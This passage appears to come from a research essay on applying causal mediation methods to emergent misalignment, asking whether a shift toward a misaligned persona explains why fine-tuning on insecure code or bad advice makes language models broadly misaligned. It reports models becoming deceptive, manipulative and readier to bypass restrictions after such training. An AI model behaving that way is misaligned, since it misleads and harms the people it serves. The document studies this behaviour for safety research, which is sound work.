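The equations for a fine-tune already contain a confounder, because the chance elements of a run, U, affect both the persona shift and the outcome. For example, some orderings of the training examples might change the weights more than others, and runs with those orderings might end with both a larger persona shift and weaker refusals. Larger shifts would then go with more misalignment across seeds, and the persona effect computed with the mediation formula would include harm caused by the weaker refusals.

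Starting every run from identical weights removes one confounder, the prior persona, which affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y. Repeating the run with different seeds shows how much the results still vary, but not why. A researcher could also randomize the mediator by setting the persona coordinate to random values, something few medical researchers can do. However, a value set by hand may not have the same effect as one produced by training.

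### Confounders that the exposure changes

A confounder is a more serious problem when the exposure affects it. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression partly by helping people find work. But the workshops may also have increased participants' confidence, which could help them find work and improve their mood directly. Confidence would then confound the relationship between the mediator (work) and the outcome (mood), while itself being affected by the exposure (the workshops).

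Measuring confidence does not solve the problem. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show why with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random error ε. If L is the confounder, then

M(a') = f_M(a', L(a'), ε_M) and Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, L(a), ε_Y).

The mediator depends on a person's confidence without the workshop, L(a'), while the outcome depends on the same person's confidence with it, L(a). Both values depend on the same error, ε_L. Correcting for their relationship would require knowing how they vary together across people, but nobody ever observes both for one person.

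This condition is particularly hard to defend for fine-tuning, because training changes many things at once. Vetter and colleagues studied four models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features. Only 7–27% of features shifted, but in all four models misaligned training amplified features for bypassing restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay.

Other changes come from fine-tuning of any kind. Nadaf measured the log-probability a model assigned to a fixed set of misaligned answers before and after training. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats (natural-logarithm units), and training on a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115.2. Only the bad mixture made the model broadly misaligned, with 26.9% of judged answers misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless mixture. Every fine-tune also raised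 the log-probability of aligned answers, for reasons Nadaf did not identify.

Several such changes could affect both the persona and the outcome:

- **Refusal.** If training weakens refusals, the model starts more harmful answers. Those answers count as misaligned, and the harmful text already written can raise the persona coordinate for the words that follow.
- **Formatting.** A model trained to reply only in code may answer a personal question in code, which changes both its activations and the judge's scores.
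- **Fluency.** Less fluent text has different activations, and its low coherence score can keep a misaligned answer from being counted.
- **Forgetting.** A model that loses some of its earlier training may express the Assistant character less strongly and also give worse advice for unrelated reasons.

A matched control removes these changes from the total effect only if both datasets cause them equally. Secure code probably affects formatting the same way insecure code does, but the two may affect refusals differently. A researcher could treat refusal and persona as one mediator, but would then be measuring the effect through both together rather than through the persona alone.

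### Cross-world independence

The remaining condition, cross-world independence, can fail even when all the others hold. Robins and colleagues imagine two studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In one, a trial (A = 1), researchers randomly assign who takes the drug, and a clinic treats the eye inflammation it sometimes causes. In the other (A = 0), people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. The mediator M is whether a person takes the drug, and the outcome Y is whether their vision is poor nine months later.

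People also differ in an unmeasured inclination to accept treatment. In the trial, this inclination cannot affect who takes the drug, but it does affect who uses the clinic and thus who keeps their sight. Outside the trial, it affects vision only through who takes the drug, so neither group has any confounding between drug and vision. But the inclination affects both Y(1, m), a person's vision in the trial, and M(0), the same person's choice about the drug outside it. The two are therefore dependent, and the mediation formula gives the wrong direct effect. A further trial that randomized both A and M would not reveal this dependence.

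Something similar could happen in a set of fine-tunes on different starting models. Suppose some models have a latent tendency toward sarcasm. Harmless data don't change the tendency, so it affects how far the persona shifts in the control run. Bad data shift every model's persona equally far, but the tendency affects how openly harmful the answers are. The runs on either dataset would show no confounding, but M(0) and Y(1, m) would still be related.

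Researchers have long disagreed about whether a causal model should assume cross-world independence. Pearl's model consists of structural equations with mutually independent errors. M(a') depends only on ε_M and Y(a, m) only on ε_Y, so the two are independent for any a and a'. Robins's single-world model assumes independence only between quantities that could occur together under one exposure. Two researchers can draw the same graph and disagree about whether the natural effects can be computed, because the same graph can represent either model.

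*A Tale of Three Frameworks* shows how much more Pearl's model assumes than the absence of unmeasured confounding. With one binary baseline variable, one binary exposure and one binary outcome, a full description of all the potential outcomes has 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding leaves 123, and Pearl's assumption of independent errors leaves 19. Computing the average total effect requires none of the 104 extra restrictions, and researchers could not test most of them even by randomizing the exposure.

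Defenders of Pearl's approach have replied that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies Robins's model but not Pearl's. The river blindness case is meant as a counterexample, and Andrews and Didelez offer another, in which a gene slows walking unless a surgeon replaces the knee and worsens scarring only after surgery. They concede that no study has found a gene with exactly these properties and that such cases are harder to imagine than ordinary confounding. The remaining disagreement is partly about how often such processes occur.

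Authors also disagree about whether the assumption is necessary. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) holds that natural effects require some form of cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez call it sufficient but not necessary, since other assumptions can replace it. For instance, if the exposure has the same effect on a given unit at every value of the mediator, the natural direct effect equals the controlled one. That alternative assumption would not help in the invented example, because bad data did much more harm when the persona was active.

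A training run resembles Pearl's structural models in that it is a set of deterministic equations plus a random seed, so Y(1, M(0)) is well defined for each seed. That does not make the errors independent, because the same seed affects both the persona shift and everything else the run learns. Xu and colleagues note that if the reference exposure is fixed in advance, as control data usually are, the cross-world condition has to hold only for the mediator under that exposure.

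### Bounds without the assumption

Researchers who reject cross-world independence can still calculate a range for each effect. In the invented example, the persona would be active under control data in 5% of runs, and the average misalignment rate with bad data and an active persona is 0.40. Under cross-world independence, the average within that 5% is also 0.40, so these runs contribute 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to the mean of Y(1, M(0)). Without the assumption, their average could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so they could contribute between 0 and 0.05. By similar reasoning, the other 95% of runs contribute between 0 and 0.02.

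The mean of Y(1, M(0)) therefore lies between 0 and 0.07, compared with the mediation formula's estimate of 0.039. Subtracting the control rate of 0.010 gives a pure direct effect between −0.010 and 0.060. Since the total effect is 0.238, the total indirect effect is between 0.178 and 0.248, or 75–104% of the total. We could still conclude that most of the effect passes through the persona shift. The other decomposition gives much wider bounds, with a pure indirect effect between −0.010 and 0.190 (−4% to 80% of the total), which is compatible with almost any conclusion.

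More runs would not narrow these ranges, because they reflect missing knowledge, not sampling error. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting them because they show how much of a precise estimate depends on the cross-world assumption. Robins and colleagues describe such bounds as sharp, meaning that the true effect could lie at either end. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that they are valid but not necessarily sharp, so a narrower range may sometimes be possible. The bounds drop only the cross-world assumption, so the true effect may lie outside them if the mediator and outcome share an unmeasured cause, as they probably do in fine-tuning.

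### Computing a nested counterfactual inside a network

A doctor could observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient only in a crossover trial that returns the patient to their original state between treatments, and such trials are rare. A neural network is easier to rerun because its weights do not change while it answers a question.

Jesse Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the general method using two versions of a review, one positive (x) and one negative (x'). The researcher runs the model on x and saves an internal activation, e(x), then runs the model on x' with the saved activation substituted in. Comparing the output of this mixed case with the ordinary output for x gives the direct effect of changing the review, and comparing it with the ordinary output for x' gives the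 indirect effect through the activation. The method needs no cross-world assumption, because the researcher computes the mixed case instead of inferring it from averages.

The same method works with one prompt and two models. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version in both directions. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the activations are enough to produce a behavior, and copying the other way tests whether the behavior persists without them. The two models soon generate different words, so their later activations come from different texts. To avoid this, researchers can copy only the activations for the prompt or run both models on the same answer.

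This calculation treats the finished weights as the exposure and the activations during a single answer as the mediator. It can measure how much of the difference between two finished models passes through those activations, which is a narrower question than how much of training's effect passed through the persona shift.

### Why training is harder

During training, the mediator is a trajectory, M_1, M_2, …, M_T, with one value per step. The persona coordinate at step 100 affects the loss at that step, and therefore the weight update and all later steps. For example, an early shift could weaken the model's refusals, and they would stay weaker even if a researcher reset the coordinate after training. In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the persona directions throughout training prevented all the measured misalignment, but projecting them out only after training removed about a third of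 it.

A simpler case shows that a component can affect the course of training even if the finished network hardly needs it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the right label among examples earlier in a sequence. The second layer had eight attention heads, which move information between tokens. After training, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. But the network learned more slowly when it was trained with just one of these heads active.

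The effect of an internal state can change sign during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested models on completing a span of years, where the end year should be later than the start year. At step 1,000 of training, replacing the internal state for the start year with the state for a different year raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32. In fully trained models, the same replacement lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74. A measurement at the last checkpoint would therefore give the wrong sign for the state's effect early in training.

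Statisticians have methods for mediators that change over time, and *A causal approach to functional mediation analysis* (Coffman, Dziak and colleagues, 2021) applies one to a smoking-cessation intervention. But measuring the mediator repeatedly does not remove the confounding problem. If the mediator is the persona coordinate at step 200, the coordinate at step 100 is a confounder that the exposure has already changed. Breum and colleagues describe the same structure for any mediator measured twice.

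### Twin runs in lockstep

A researcher with full control of the computation could avoid most of these problems by making the persona follow the same trajectory throughout training as it does in a control run. This would require two runs in lockstep, with the same starting weights and seed, one on bad data and the other on matched control data. Before training, the researcher would extract a persona direction v, scaled to length 1, from the starting model. Each training step would then go as follows.

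1. The control model reads the current batch of bad data without learning from it, and the researcher records its persona coordinate at every token.
2. The other model reads the same batch. At each token, the researcher replaces its activation h with h − (v·h)v + (v·h_C)v, where h_C is the control model's activation. This changes the persona coordinate to the control value and leaves the rest of h alone.
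3. The second model updates its weights on the bad data, with the replacement in place.
4. The control model updates its weights on its own batch of control data.

The control model must read the bad data because activations depend on the text as well as on the weights. The copying must also continue when the finished model answers test questions, or its persona coordinate could move away from the control value. This run, a run with the copying reversed, and the ordinary runs together give all four outcomes for a seed.

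| Training data | Persona coordinate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Control | left alone | Y(0) |
| Bad | left alone | Y(1) |
| Bad | copied from the control run | Y(1, M(0)) |
| Control | copied from the bad-data run | Y(0, M(1)) |

Subtraction gives both decompositions, and averaging over seeds gives the population effects. The researcher would not need cross-world independence or overlapping persona shifts, and would not have to adjust for refusal or fluency, which would take whatever values the run produced. The design takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, since each copied step adds one pass through a second model.

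Inserting a coordinate during training depends heavily on consistency. The inserted coordinate is a constant, so no gradient passes through it to earlier layers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) altered a network's internal representation during training and lists similar side effects, including changes in gradient flow and in the optimizer's running estimates. It calls its evidence "interventional" and not "causal" because it could not rule out these side effects as explanations. Another run could check for them here. Under consistency, Y(1, M(1)) = Y(1), so copying the coordinate from an ordinary bad-data run into a second run with the same data and seed should leave the misalignment rate unchanged. Any difference would measure the disturbance caused by copying.

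No published study appears to have carried out this design, although most of its parts exist. Singh and colleagues held activations at chosen values from the start of training, a technique they call clamping. The sudden fall in loss took about 200,000 iterations in their full network and about 75,000 when they clamped the first layer's computation. They used idealized values, such as a perfect attention pattern, rather than values from a control run. But their software accepts values that depend on the input and the model, and they suggest combining clamping with causal mediation analysis throughout training.

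*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also comes close. It teaches a network a chosen causal structure by copying activations from one input to another during weight updates, but both inputs go through the same network. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on neural networks, supports this kind of training.

Among experiments on misalignment itself, Nadaf's projection during training is the nearest equivalent. It sets the persona component to zero instead of to the control run's value, so it corresponds more closely to a controlled direct effect than to a natural direct effect.

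## Experiments and effect measures that avoid the cross-world assumption

Most of the evidence that a persona shift causes misalignment consists of separate findings that harmful fine-tuning moves the persona and that moving the persona changes behavior. Vetter and colleagues, for example, found that misaligned training amplifies persona features, and that steering individual features can raise or lower misalignment. Together, these findings do not establish that the persona shift mediates the effect of the training. Inferring mediation from them, which social scientists call the causal-chain approach, can even give the wrong sign for the mediated effect.

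### Two positive links and a negative indirect effect

The counterexample in *Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2009) has four groups of units, which could be starting models. M is 1 if the misaligned persona is active after training, and Y is 1 if the model is misaligned. For simplicity, the data affect Y only through M.

| Share of models | M(0), after control data | M(1), after bad data | Y if M = 0 | Y if M = 1 | Indirect effect |
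|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three averages are:

- effect of the data on the persona: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.2
- effect of the persona on the outcome: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = +0.2
- indirect effect: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.2

Bad data activate the persona on average, and an active persona makes models more misaligned on average. Yet the effect of the data through the persona is to make models less misaligned, because the persona causes misalignment only in the 60% of models whose persona the data do not change. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that an indirect effect depends on whether the units whose mediator changes most are also the ones whose outcome responds most to the mediator. Here the two average effects are 0.2 each, so their product is 0.04,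 and the covariance between the two effects across models is −0.24. The indirect effect is the sum of the product and the covariance, 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20.

Real models may never differ this sharply, but a weaker version is plausible. If the models whose personas shift most easily also depend least on the persona for their answers, multiplying the two links will overstate the indirect effect. The risk is probably smaller in a study of one starting model, where only the seeds differ, than in one that pools several model families.

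Even if every unit responded identically, the causal chain would still need other assumptions, including that the exposure and mediator do not interact. Researchers often measure the second link by steering the original model, before any harmful training. In the earlier invented example, this would give the persona's effect without bad data (0.20), not its effect after bad data (0.38).

### Parallel designs

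Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, propose several experiments that yield more information by manipulating the mediator. None of them can measure an indirect effect unless the manipulation affects the outcome only through the mediator, which is the consistency condition again.

In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide the units between two experiments. In the first, they randomize only the exposure and estimate the total effect. In the second, they randomize both the exposure and the mediator and estimate the controlled direct effects. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect if the exposure and mediator do not interact in any unit.

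Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Brain scans had shown that a region of the prefrontal cortex becomes active when people consider unfair offers. Other researchers then disrupted that region with magnetic pulses. All participants wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was stimulating them, which makes it more credible that the manipulation affected their responses only through that region. But the stimulation changed responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones, so the no-interaction assumption probably fails.

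A parallel design for fine-tuning would leave some runs alone and, in the others, hold the persona coordinate at a randomly chosen high or low value throughout training and testing. Nadaf checked for side effects of a similar manipulation by removing a random subspace of the same size, which changed nothing. Removing just any subspace therefore probably doesn't prevent misalignment. However, the interventions that worked during training also reduced the model's capabilities, so they affected more than its character.

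The no-interaction assumption may be a greater problem. In the invented example, the total effect was 0.238, and the controlled direct effect was 0.02 with the persona inactive and 0.20 with it active. If the researcher activates the persona in half of the manipulated runs, the average direct effect is 0.11 and the estimated indirect effect is 0.128. Activating it in a tenth of them gives an estimate of 0.200, so the result would depend largely on the proportion the researcher chose. The correct indirect effect was 0.209 or 0.110, depending on the decomposition.

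*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a survey experiment on how Americans choose between candidates for mayor. Telling voters a candidate's party changes the measured effect of the candidate's other attributes. That change combines an indirect effect through party with an interaction, and in the experiment it did not always correspond to an indirect effect.

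Researchers can test whether the exposure and mediator interact on average, because the second experiment measures the mean outcome for every combination of the two. But the no-interaction assumption has to hold for each unit. Imai and colleagues describe a population with two equally common types of people whose interactions cancel out. For this population, the parallel design estimates an indirect effect of 0, but the true value is 1.

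Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design still gives a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment in which news stories about immigration affected people's anxiety and their views on policy. The true indirect effect was 0.301. Randomizing only the exposure gave a range of −0.175 to 0.825. The parallel design narrowed it to 0.090 to 0.693, which is enough to show that the effect is positive.

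### Crossover designs

In the crossover design, every unit goes through both conditions. The researcher applies one exposure and records the mediator, then switches the exposure while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The second outcome is Y(1, M(0)) or Y(0, M(1)), depending on the order, so the design measures the nested counterfactual directly and needs neither cross-world independence nor the no-interaction assumption. It does require the absence of carry-over, meaning that the first condition leaves no trace that affects the second outcome.

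People remember earlier treatments, so carry-over is often a problem in human studies. Imai and colleagues proposed a study of hiring discrimination that avoids this problem. Researchers would send out the real résumés of Black applicants, then send the same résumés to other employers with the names changed to ones common among white applicants. The applicants' qualifications, the mediator, would stay at their natural values. In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician Fabrizia Mealli said the designs are most convincing in cases like this, where the manipulation does not involve people directly.

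The twin-run procedure is a crossover design in which the mediator is a whole trajectory. Because a model checkpoint is easy to copy, both runs can start from the same saved weights, which removes carry-over completely. Training one model on the control data and then on the bad data would not remove it, because the weights would retain the effects of the first dataset. The procedure still requires the assumption that copying has no effect of its own.

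Mealli also objected that some treated units might never naturally reach the mediator value they would have had without treatment. If bad data always move the persona, for example, ordinary fine-tuning on bad data would never produce a model with its persona coordinate at the control value. A researcher could still hold the coordinate there and measure the model's misalignment rate. The result would help explain the effect of the bad data, but it might not predict the behavior of any model a developer would release.

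### Nudging the mediator

Fixing a mediator at an exact value is a strong intervention, which makes side effects more likely. Encouragement designs use a randomly assigned nudge instead. In the parallel version, the researcher randomizes the exposure, then nudges the mediator up in some units and down in others, and leaves the rest alone. In a study of anxiety, the nudge might be a request to write about a frightening memory. In the second period of the crossover version, the researcher nudges a randomly chosen group of units toward the mediator values they had in the first period and leaves the others alone. Comparing the two groups shows what proportion of units respond to the nudge.

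The nudge must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and it must not move any unit's mediator opposite to the intended direction. Writing about fear could violate the second condition, because it calms some people. The crossover version also requires that no effects carry over from the first period to the second. Even when these assumptions hold, the designs are most informative about the units whose mediators follow the nudge. For those units, the crossover version can give an exact average indirect effect, while the parallel version gives only a range.

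In fine-tuning, the nudge could be a small penalty on the persona coordinate, too weak to fix it at a particular value. The penalty would change the training objective, so the researcher would have to check that it affected the answers only through the persona coordinate. Unlike in human studies, the researcher could repeat each run with the same seed, with and without the penalty, and see which runs responded. But a result for those runs might be hard to apply elsewhere. Carlo Berzuini, another discussant of the paper by Imai and colleagues, questioned whether responding to a nudge is a stable trait even in people. In a set of fine-tunes from one starting model, whether a run responds might depend only on the order of the training examples.

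### Drawing the persona at random

Researchers can also avoid the cross-world assumption by measuring a different effect. Interventional effects replace M(a'), the unit's own mediator value under exposure a', with G(a'), a random draw from the values of M(a') among units with the same baseline variables:

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

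*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that these effects are defined for groups, whereas natural effects are defined first for individuals. In a fine-tuning experiment, a researcher could save the persona trajectories from many control runs and give each bad-data run a randomly chosen trajectory instead of the one from its matched control run.

Interventional effects can also handle confounders that the exposure changes, as long as the researcher has measured them. Suppose L is the model's refusal rate after training, and it affects both the persona and the misalignment rate. Leaving out baseline variables, the interventional indirect effect is then

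Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | A = 1) × {P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)}.

Refusals keep the distribution they have after training on bad data, and only the distribution of the persona changes. Unlike the natural effects, the resulting effect does not depend on how a run's refusals under one dataset relate to the refusals the same run would have under the other.

However, an interventional indirect effect may not describe a mechanism. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual unit has one. Unlike natural indirect effects, interventional ones can fail to meet this standard.

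Suppose that in half of all runs, bad data always activate the persona, but the persona has no effect on the answers. In the other half, an active persona would raise the misalignment rate by 40 percentage points, but neither dataset activates it. No baseline variable distinguishes the two halves. The persona therefore mediates no effect in any run. But if each run's persona state were drawn at random from the bad-data runs, the persona would be active half the time, including in runs where it does harm. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 percentage points. Miles's counterexample has a similar structure and shows that the error can approach 25 points in either direction.

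Defenders of interventional effects have replied that such cases should be extremely rare, because the units whose mediator responds to the exposure would have to be entirely separate from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles shows that if the two groups are assumed to overlap, a nonzero interventional effect would mean that mediation occurs in at least some units, but the effect's sign could still be wrong, even if every individual effect had the same sign.

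The interventional indirect effect also has the wrong sign in the causal-chain counterexample. The persona is active in 60% of the models after bad data and in 40% after control data, so the effect is 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04, although the natural indirect effect is −0.20. Because the bad data act only through the persona, the interventional direct effect is zero, and the two interventional effects sum to +0.04 rather than to the total effect of −0.20.

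Nabi and Benkeser describe the interventional effect as the answer to a policy question about changing the mediator's distribution, and add that doctors will rarely assign mediator values at random. Developers also have little reason to assign them at random. A developer who wanted to suppress a misaligned persona would suppress it in every run, and the controlled direct effect describes the result. Interventional effects are more useful to a researcher who has finished models and good measurements of refusal and persona, but cannot repeat the training.

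### Splitting the exposure

Separable effects do not involve manipulating the mediator. The researcher divides the exposure A into a component A_M that acts on the outcome only through the mediator and a component A_Y that acts only outside it. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) uses the example of chemotherapy, with one component that causes severe toxicity and another that affects survival by killing cancer cells. Write Y(a_Y, a_M) for the outcome when the components take the values a_Y and a_M. The effects are then

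separable direct effect = E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

separable indirect effect = E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(1, 0)].

The nicotine-free cigarettes discussed by Robins and colleagues would provide the middle case, Y(1, 0). Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins cause them only in other ways. A person who switches to nicotine-free cigarettes then has a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a nonsmoker's blood pressure. Y(1, M(0)) describes the same combination, but here it occurs in a single world, and no one has to control blood pressure directly. If the outcome and mediator also share no unmeasured cause, researchers can use the mediation formula to predict these people's risk from data on ordinary smokers and people who have quit. They could later test the prediction in a trial with all four combinations of nicotine and toxins.

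This approach suits fine-tuning because the exposure includes a dataset, and researchers can rewrite text far more easily than they can redesign a drug. Insecure code, for example, might affect a model through the vulnerabilities themselves and through what they imply about their author's intentions. Researchers can separate the two by writing datasets that combine the same code with different apparent intentions. Nadaf has already compared intentions using byte-identical code.

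Suppose the apparent intention is A_M and the code is A_Y. Y(1, 0) is then the result of an ordinary fine-tune on insecure code with an innocent purpose. The researcher does not need to choose a persona direction, or alter activations and risk side effects. As *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) points out, defining separable effects requires no intervention on the intermediate variable. This is a considerable advantage when that variable is a persona, because researchers disagree about how to measure one. The results would also be useful in practice, since a developer can remove a harmful component from a dataset.

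In medicine, the hybrid treatment often does not exist yet, so researchers must predict its effect from the original treatment. A fine-tuning researcher can train on the hybrid dataset and measure the effect directly. In the invented example, the mediation formula gave a misalignment rate of 3.9% for bad data combined with the persona that control data produces. If researchers could split the bad data cleanly, fine-tuning on the hybrid should give about the same rate. A rate of 10% would show that the components were not cleanly separated or that another assumption behind the formula was wrong.

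### Keeping each component on its own path

For a separable effect to measure mediation, each component must act only on its own path. This is the isolation condition, and it has two parts:

- Changing A_Y does not change the mediator: M(a_Y = 1, a_M) = M(a_Y = 0, a_M).
- Changing A_M does not change the outcome once the mediator is fixed: Y(a_Y, a_M = 1, m) = Y(a_Y, a_M = 0, m).

If both parts hold for every unit, the hybrid exposure leaves the mediator at M(0), and the separable effects equal the natural ones. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, show that if the parts hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even when no unit has an indirect effect, as an interventional effect can. They conclude that the natural indirect effect remains the more fundamental measure, and that separable effects are more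 testable but less closely linked to mediation.

Researchers can't check the condition for an individual person, but they can check part of it for training runs. They could train on insecure and secure code with the same apparent intention and the same seed, and compare the resulting persona shifts. The shifts will differ somewhat because different text produces different weight updates, but the difference should be small compared with the shift caused by changing the intention. To check the second part, they could compare runs that had different apparent intentions but used the same code and ended with similar persona coordinates. The intention should make no further difference to the misalignment rate. This comparison is weaker because the runs might differ in other ways, and a direct test would again require fixing the persona.

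Isolation will often fail to some degree. Vulnerable code offered without a warning may suggest malice, so changing the code could also change the persona. A request with an openly malicious purpose might also weaken refusals without changing the persona. Rewriting can also introduce other differences. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic instruction-response pairs with the same content did. A hybrid dataset that changed both format and apparent intention would therefore confound their effects.

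*Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) allows the components to be alternative treatments, not just literal parts of the original exposure. For instance, a researcher could replace the malicious element of the code dataset with a different dataset chosen to change only the persona. This would explain the original effect only if the replacement acted through the same mechanism. Splitting a training method would be harder, because no obvious part of LoRA or full fine-tuning acts only on the persona.

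Andrews and Didelez describe a similar difficulty in knee surgery. The artificial knee's quality and the surgeon's skill are clearly separate components, but both probably affect walking speed, the mediator, so neither affects the outcome only through paths that bypass it. They add that when the exposure changes a confounder of the mediator and outcome, separable effects no longer measure mediation through that mediator alone. If insecure code and malicious intent both weaken refusals, four fine-tunes would still show how much misalignment each component causes, but not how much of it passes through the persona.

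## Changing the training data while keeping the rest fixed

The simplest hybrid dataset keeps every reply and changes only the apparent reason for it. In the educational version of the insecure-code dataset, for example, the user asks for vulnerable code for a purpose such as teaching. Training on this version did not make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code alone cannot explain the 20% misalignment rate after training on the original.

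If the isolation condition holds, the two versions give a separable indirect effect of nearly the full 20 points. That condition is harder to establish, and the result may depend on the model.

### The same code at the first training step

Nadaf tested whether the stated purpose matters from the very first weight update. The test uses a margin S, which is the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers of similar length, all to questions unrelated to the training data. Adam, the optimizer, changes every weight by the same amount on its first step, and the gradient decides only whether each weight goes up or down. For a dataset D and starting weights θ₀, the direction of the step is

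u_D = −sign(∇L_D(θ₀)),

and the step changes the margin at the rate

R_D = ∇S(θ₀) · u_D.

A positive R_D means that the update makes the misaligned answers more probable relative to the aligned ones.

Nadaf computed R_D for the insecure and educational versions of byte-identical code, using 75 groups of test prompts. R_D was higher for the insecure version in 69% of the groups. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the average difference was only about 7% of the value the two versions shared.

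R_D is much less useful for comparing different texts. The cosine similarity between the first step and the margin's gradient was 0.019 for insecure code, but 0.023 for harmless chat data and 0.032 for insecure code whose replies no longer matched their prompts. By this measure alone, harmless chat would look more dangerous than insecure code. Only the comparison on identical code isolates the effect of the stated purpose.

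The finished models' answers showed no corresponding difference. After 375 steps, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure runs and 4.5–8.0% in the educational runs, so if anything the order was reversed. Treated as a separable indirect effect, the difference (insecure minus educational) is between −6.2 and +0.7 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 points in GPT-4o.

The two results are compatible. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became only slightly misaligned on either dataset, and with 400 answers per run, chance alone can move a rate of 4% by about two points in either direction, so an effect of a point or two could easily go undetected. Still, a gradient difference at the first step evidently does not always lead to a measurable difference in behavior. The first-step values predicted how far the margin later moved on each group of prompts (correlation 0.77–0.80), but mostly because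 some prompts' margins move easily under any training.

### Controls that share the prompts

Nadaf's educational runs also show that training on control data can itself cause misalignment. The original model gave no misaligned answers in the same test, so the 4.5–8.0% rate is an effect of that training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested matched controls on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good replies, using the same settings and seed. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for an increase:

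Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

Overall, the controls had a Δ near zero. They also helped rule out the possibility that the harmful datasets had merely made the models less capable. On the four behaviors where a less capable model might score worse, the average Δ was 0.261 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. Yet the harmful datasets lowered capability by only 1.4 percentage points, and the controls raised it by 0.1.

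However, good replies are not always a neutral baseline. On deception, Δ was 0.429 for the harmful datasets and −0.114 for the controls, so training on good replies made the models more honest. The effect of the harmful data is therefore 0.429 relative to the original model and 0.543 relative to the control. The larger figure includes the benefit of the good replies as well as the harm of the bad ones.

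Using the same prompts in both datasets also leaves many differences between the replies. A bad medical answer and a good one differ in their advice, in what they imply about their author, and perhaps in tone or difficulty. Comparing models trained on the two datasets can measure the total effect of the bad replies, but it cannot show how much of that effect comes through each pathway.

### Crossing topic with task

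Askin and colleagues separately varied two features of a dataset, its topic and the task the user wants done. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the twelve combinations had 4,100 training prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned reply. They fine-tuned a model on the misaligned replies from one combination, then tested it on all twelve.

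Misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across tasks. Models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques, whatever the topic. Advice and tutoring transferred strongly to each other, possibly because both let the model tell the user directly what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could control how similar the topics and tasks were. Misalignment remained substantial on a dissimilar topic if the task stayed the same, but fell sharply on a new task even when the topics were similar.

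The test task with the most misalignment was typically the one the model had trained on. If one persona shift caused all the misalignment, we would expect the same test tasks to usually come out worst, whatever the training task. Rates would still differ between tasks, because some offer more opportunity for harm than others. Advice on a risky investment can be plausible but harmful, while a summary of a passage about math leaves very little room for harm. The result suggests either that part of the effect bypasses the persona, or that the persona shift itself differs by task, so that a single coordinate would not capture it. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the grid, because Askin and colleagues changed the data and measured only the answers.

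Comparing existing datasets is less informative because they differ in many ways at once. Drake and Eberstadt applied full fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-32B on four such datasets and had the replies rated for how explicitly harmful they were.

| Dataset | Explicitness of harm | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
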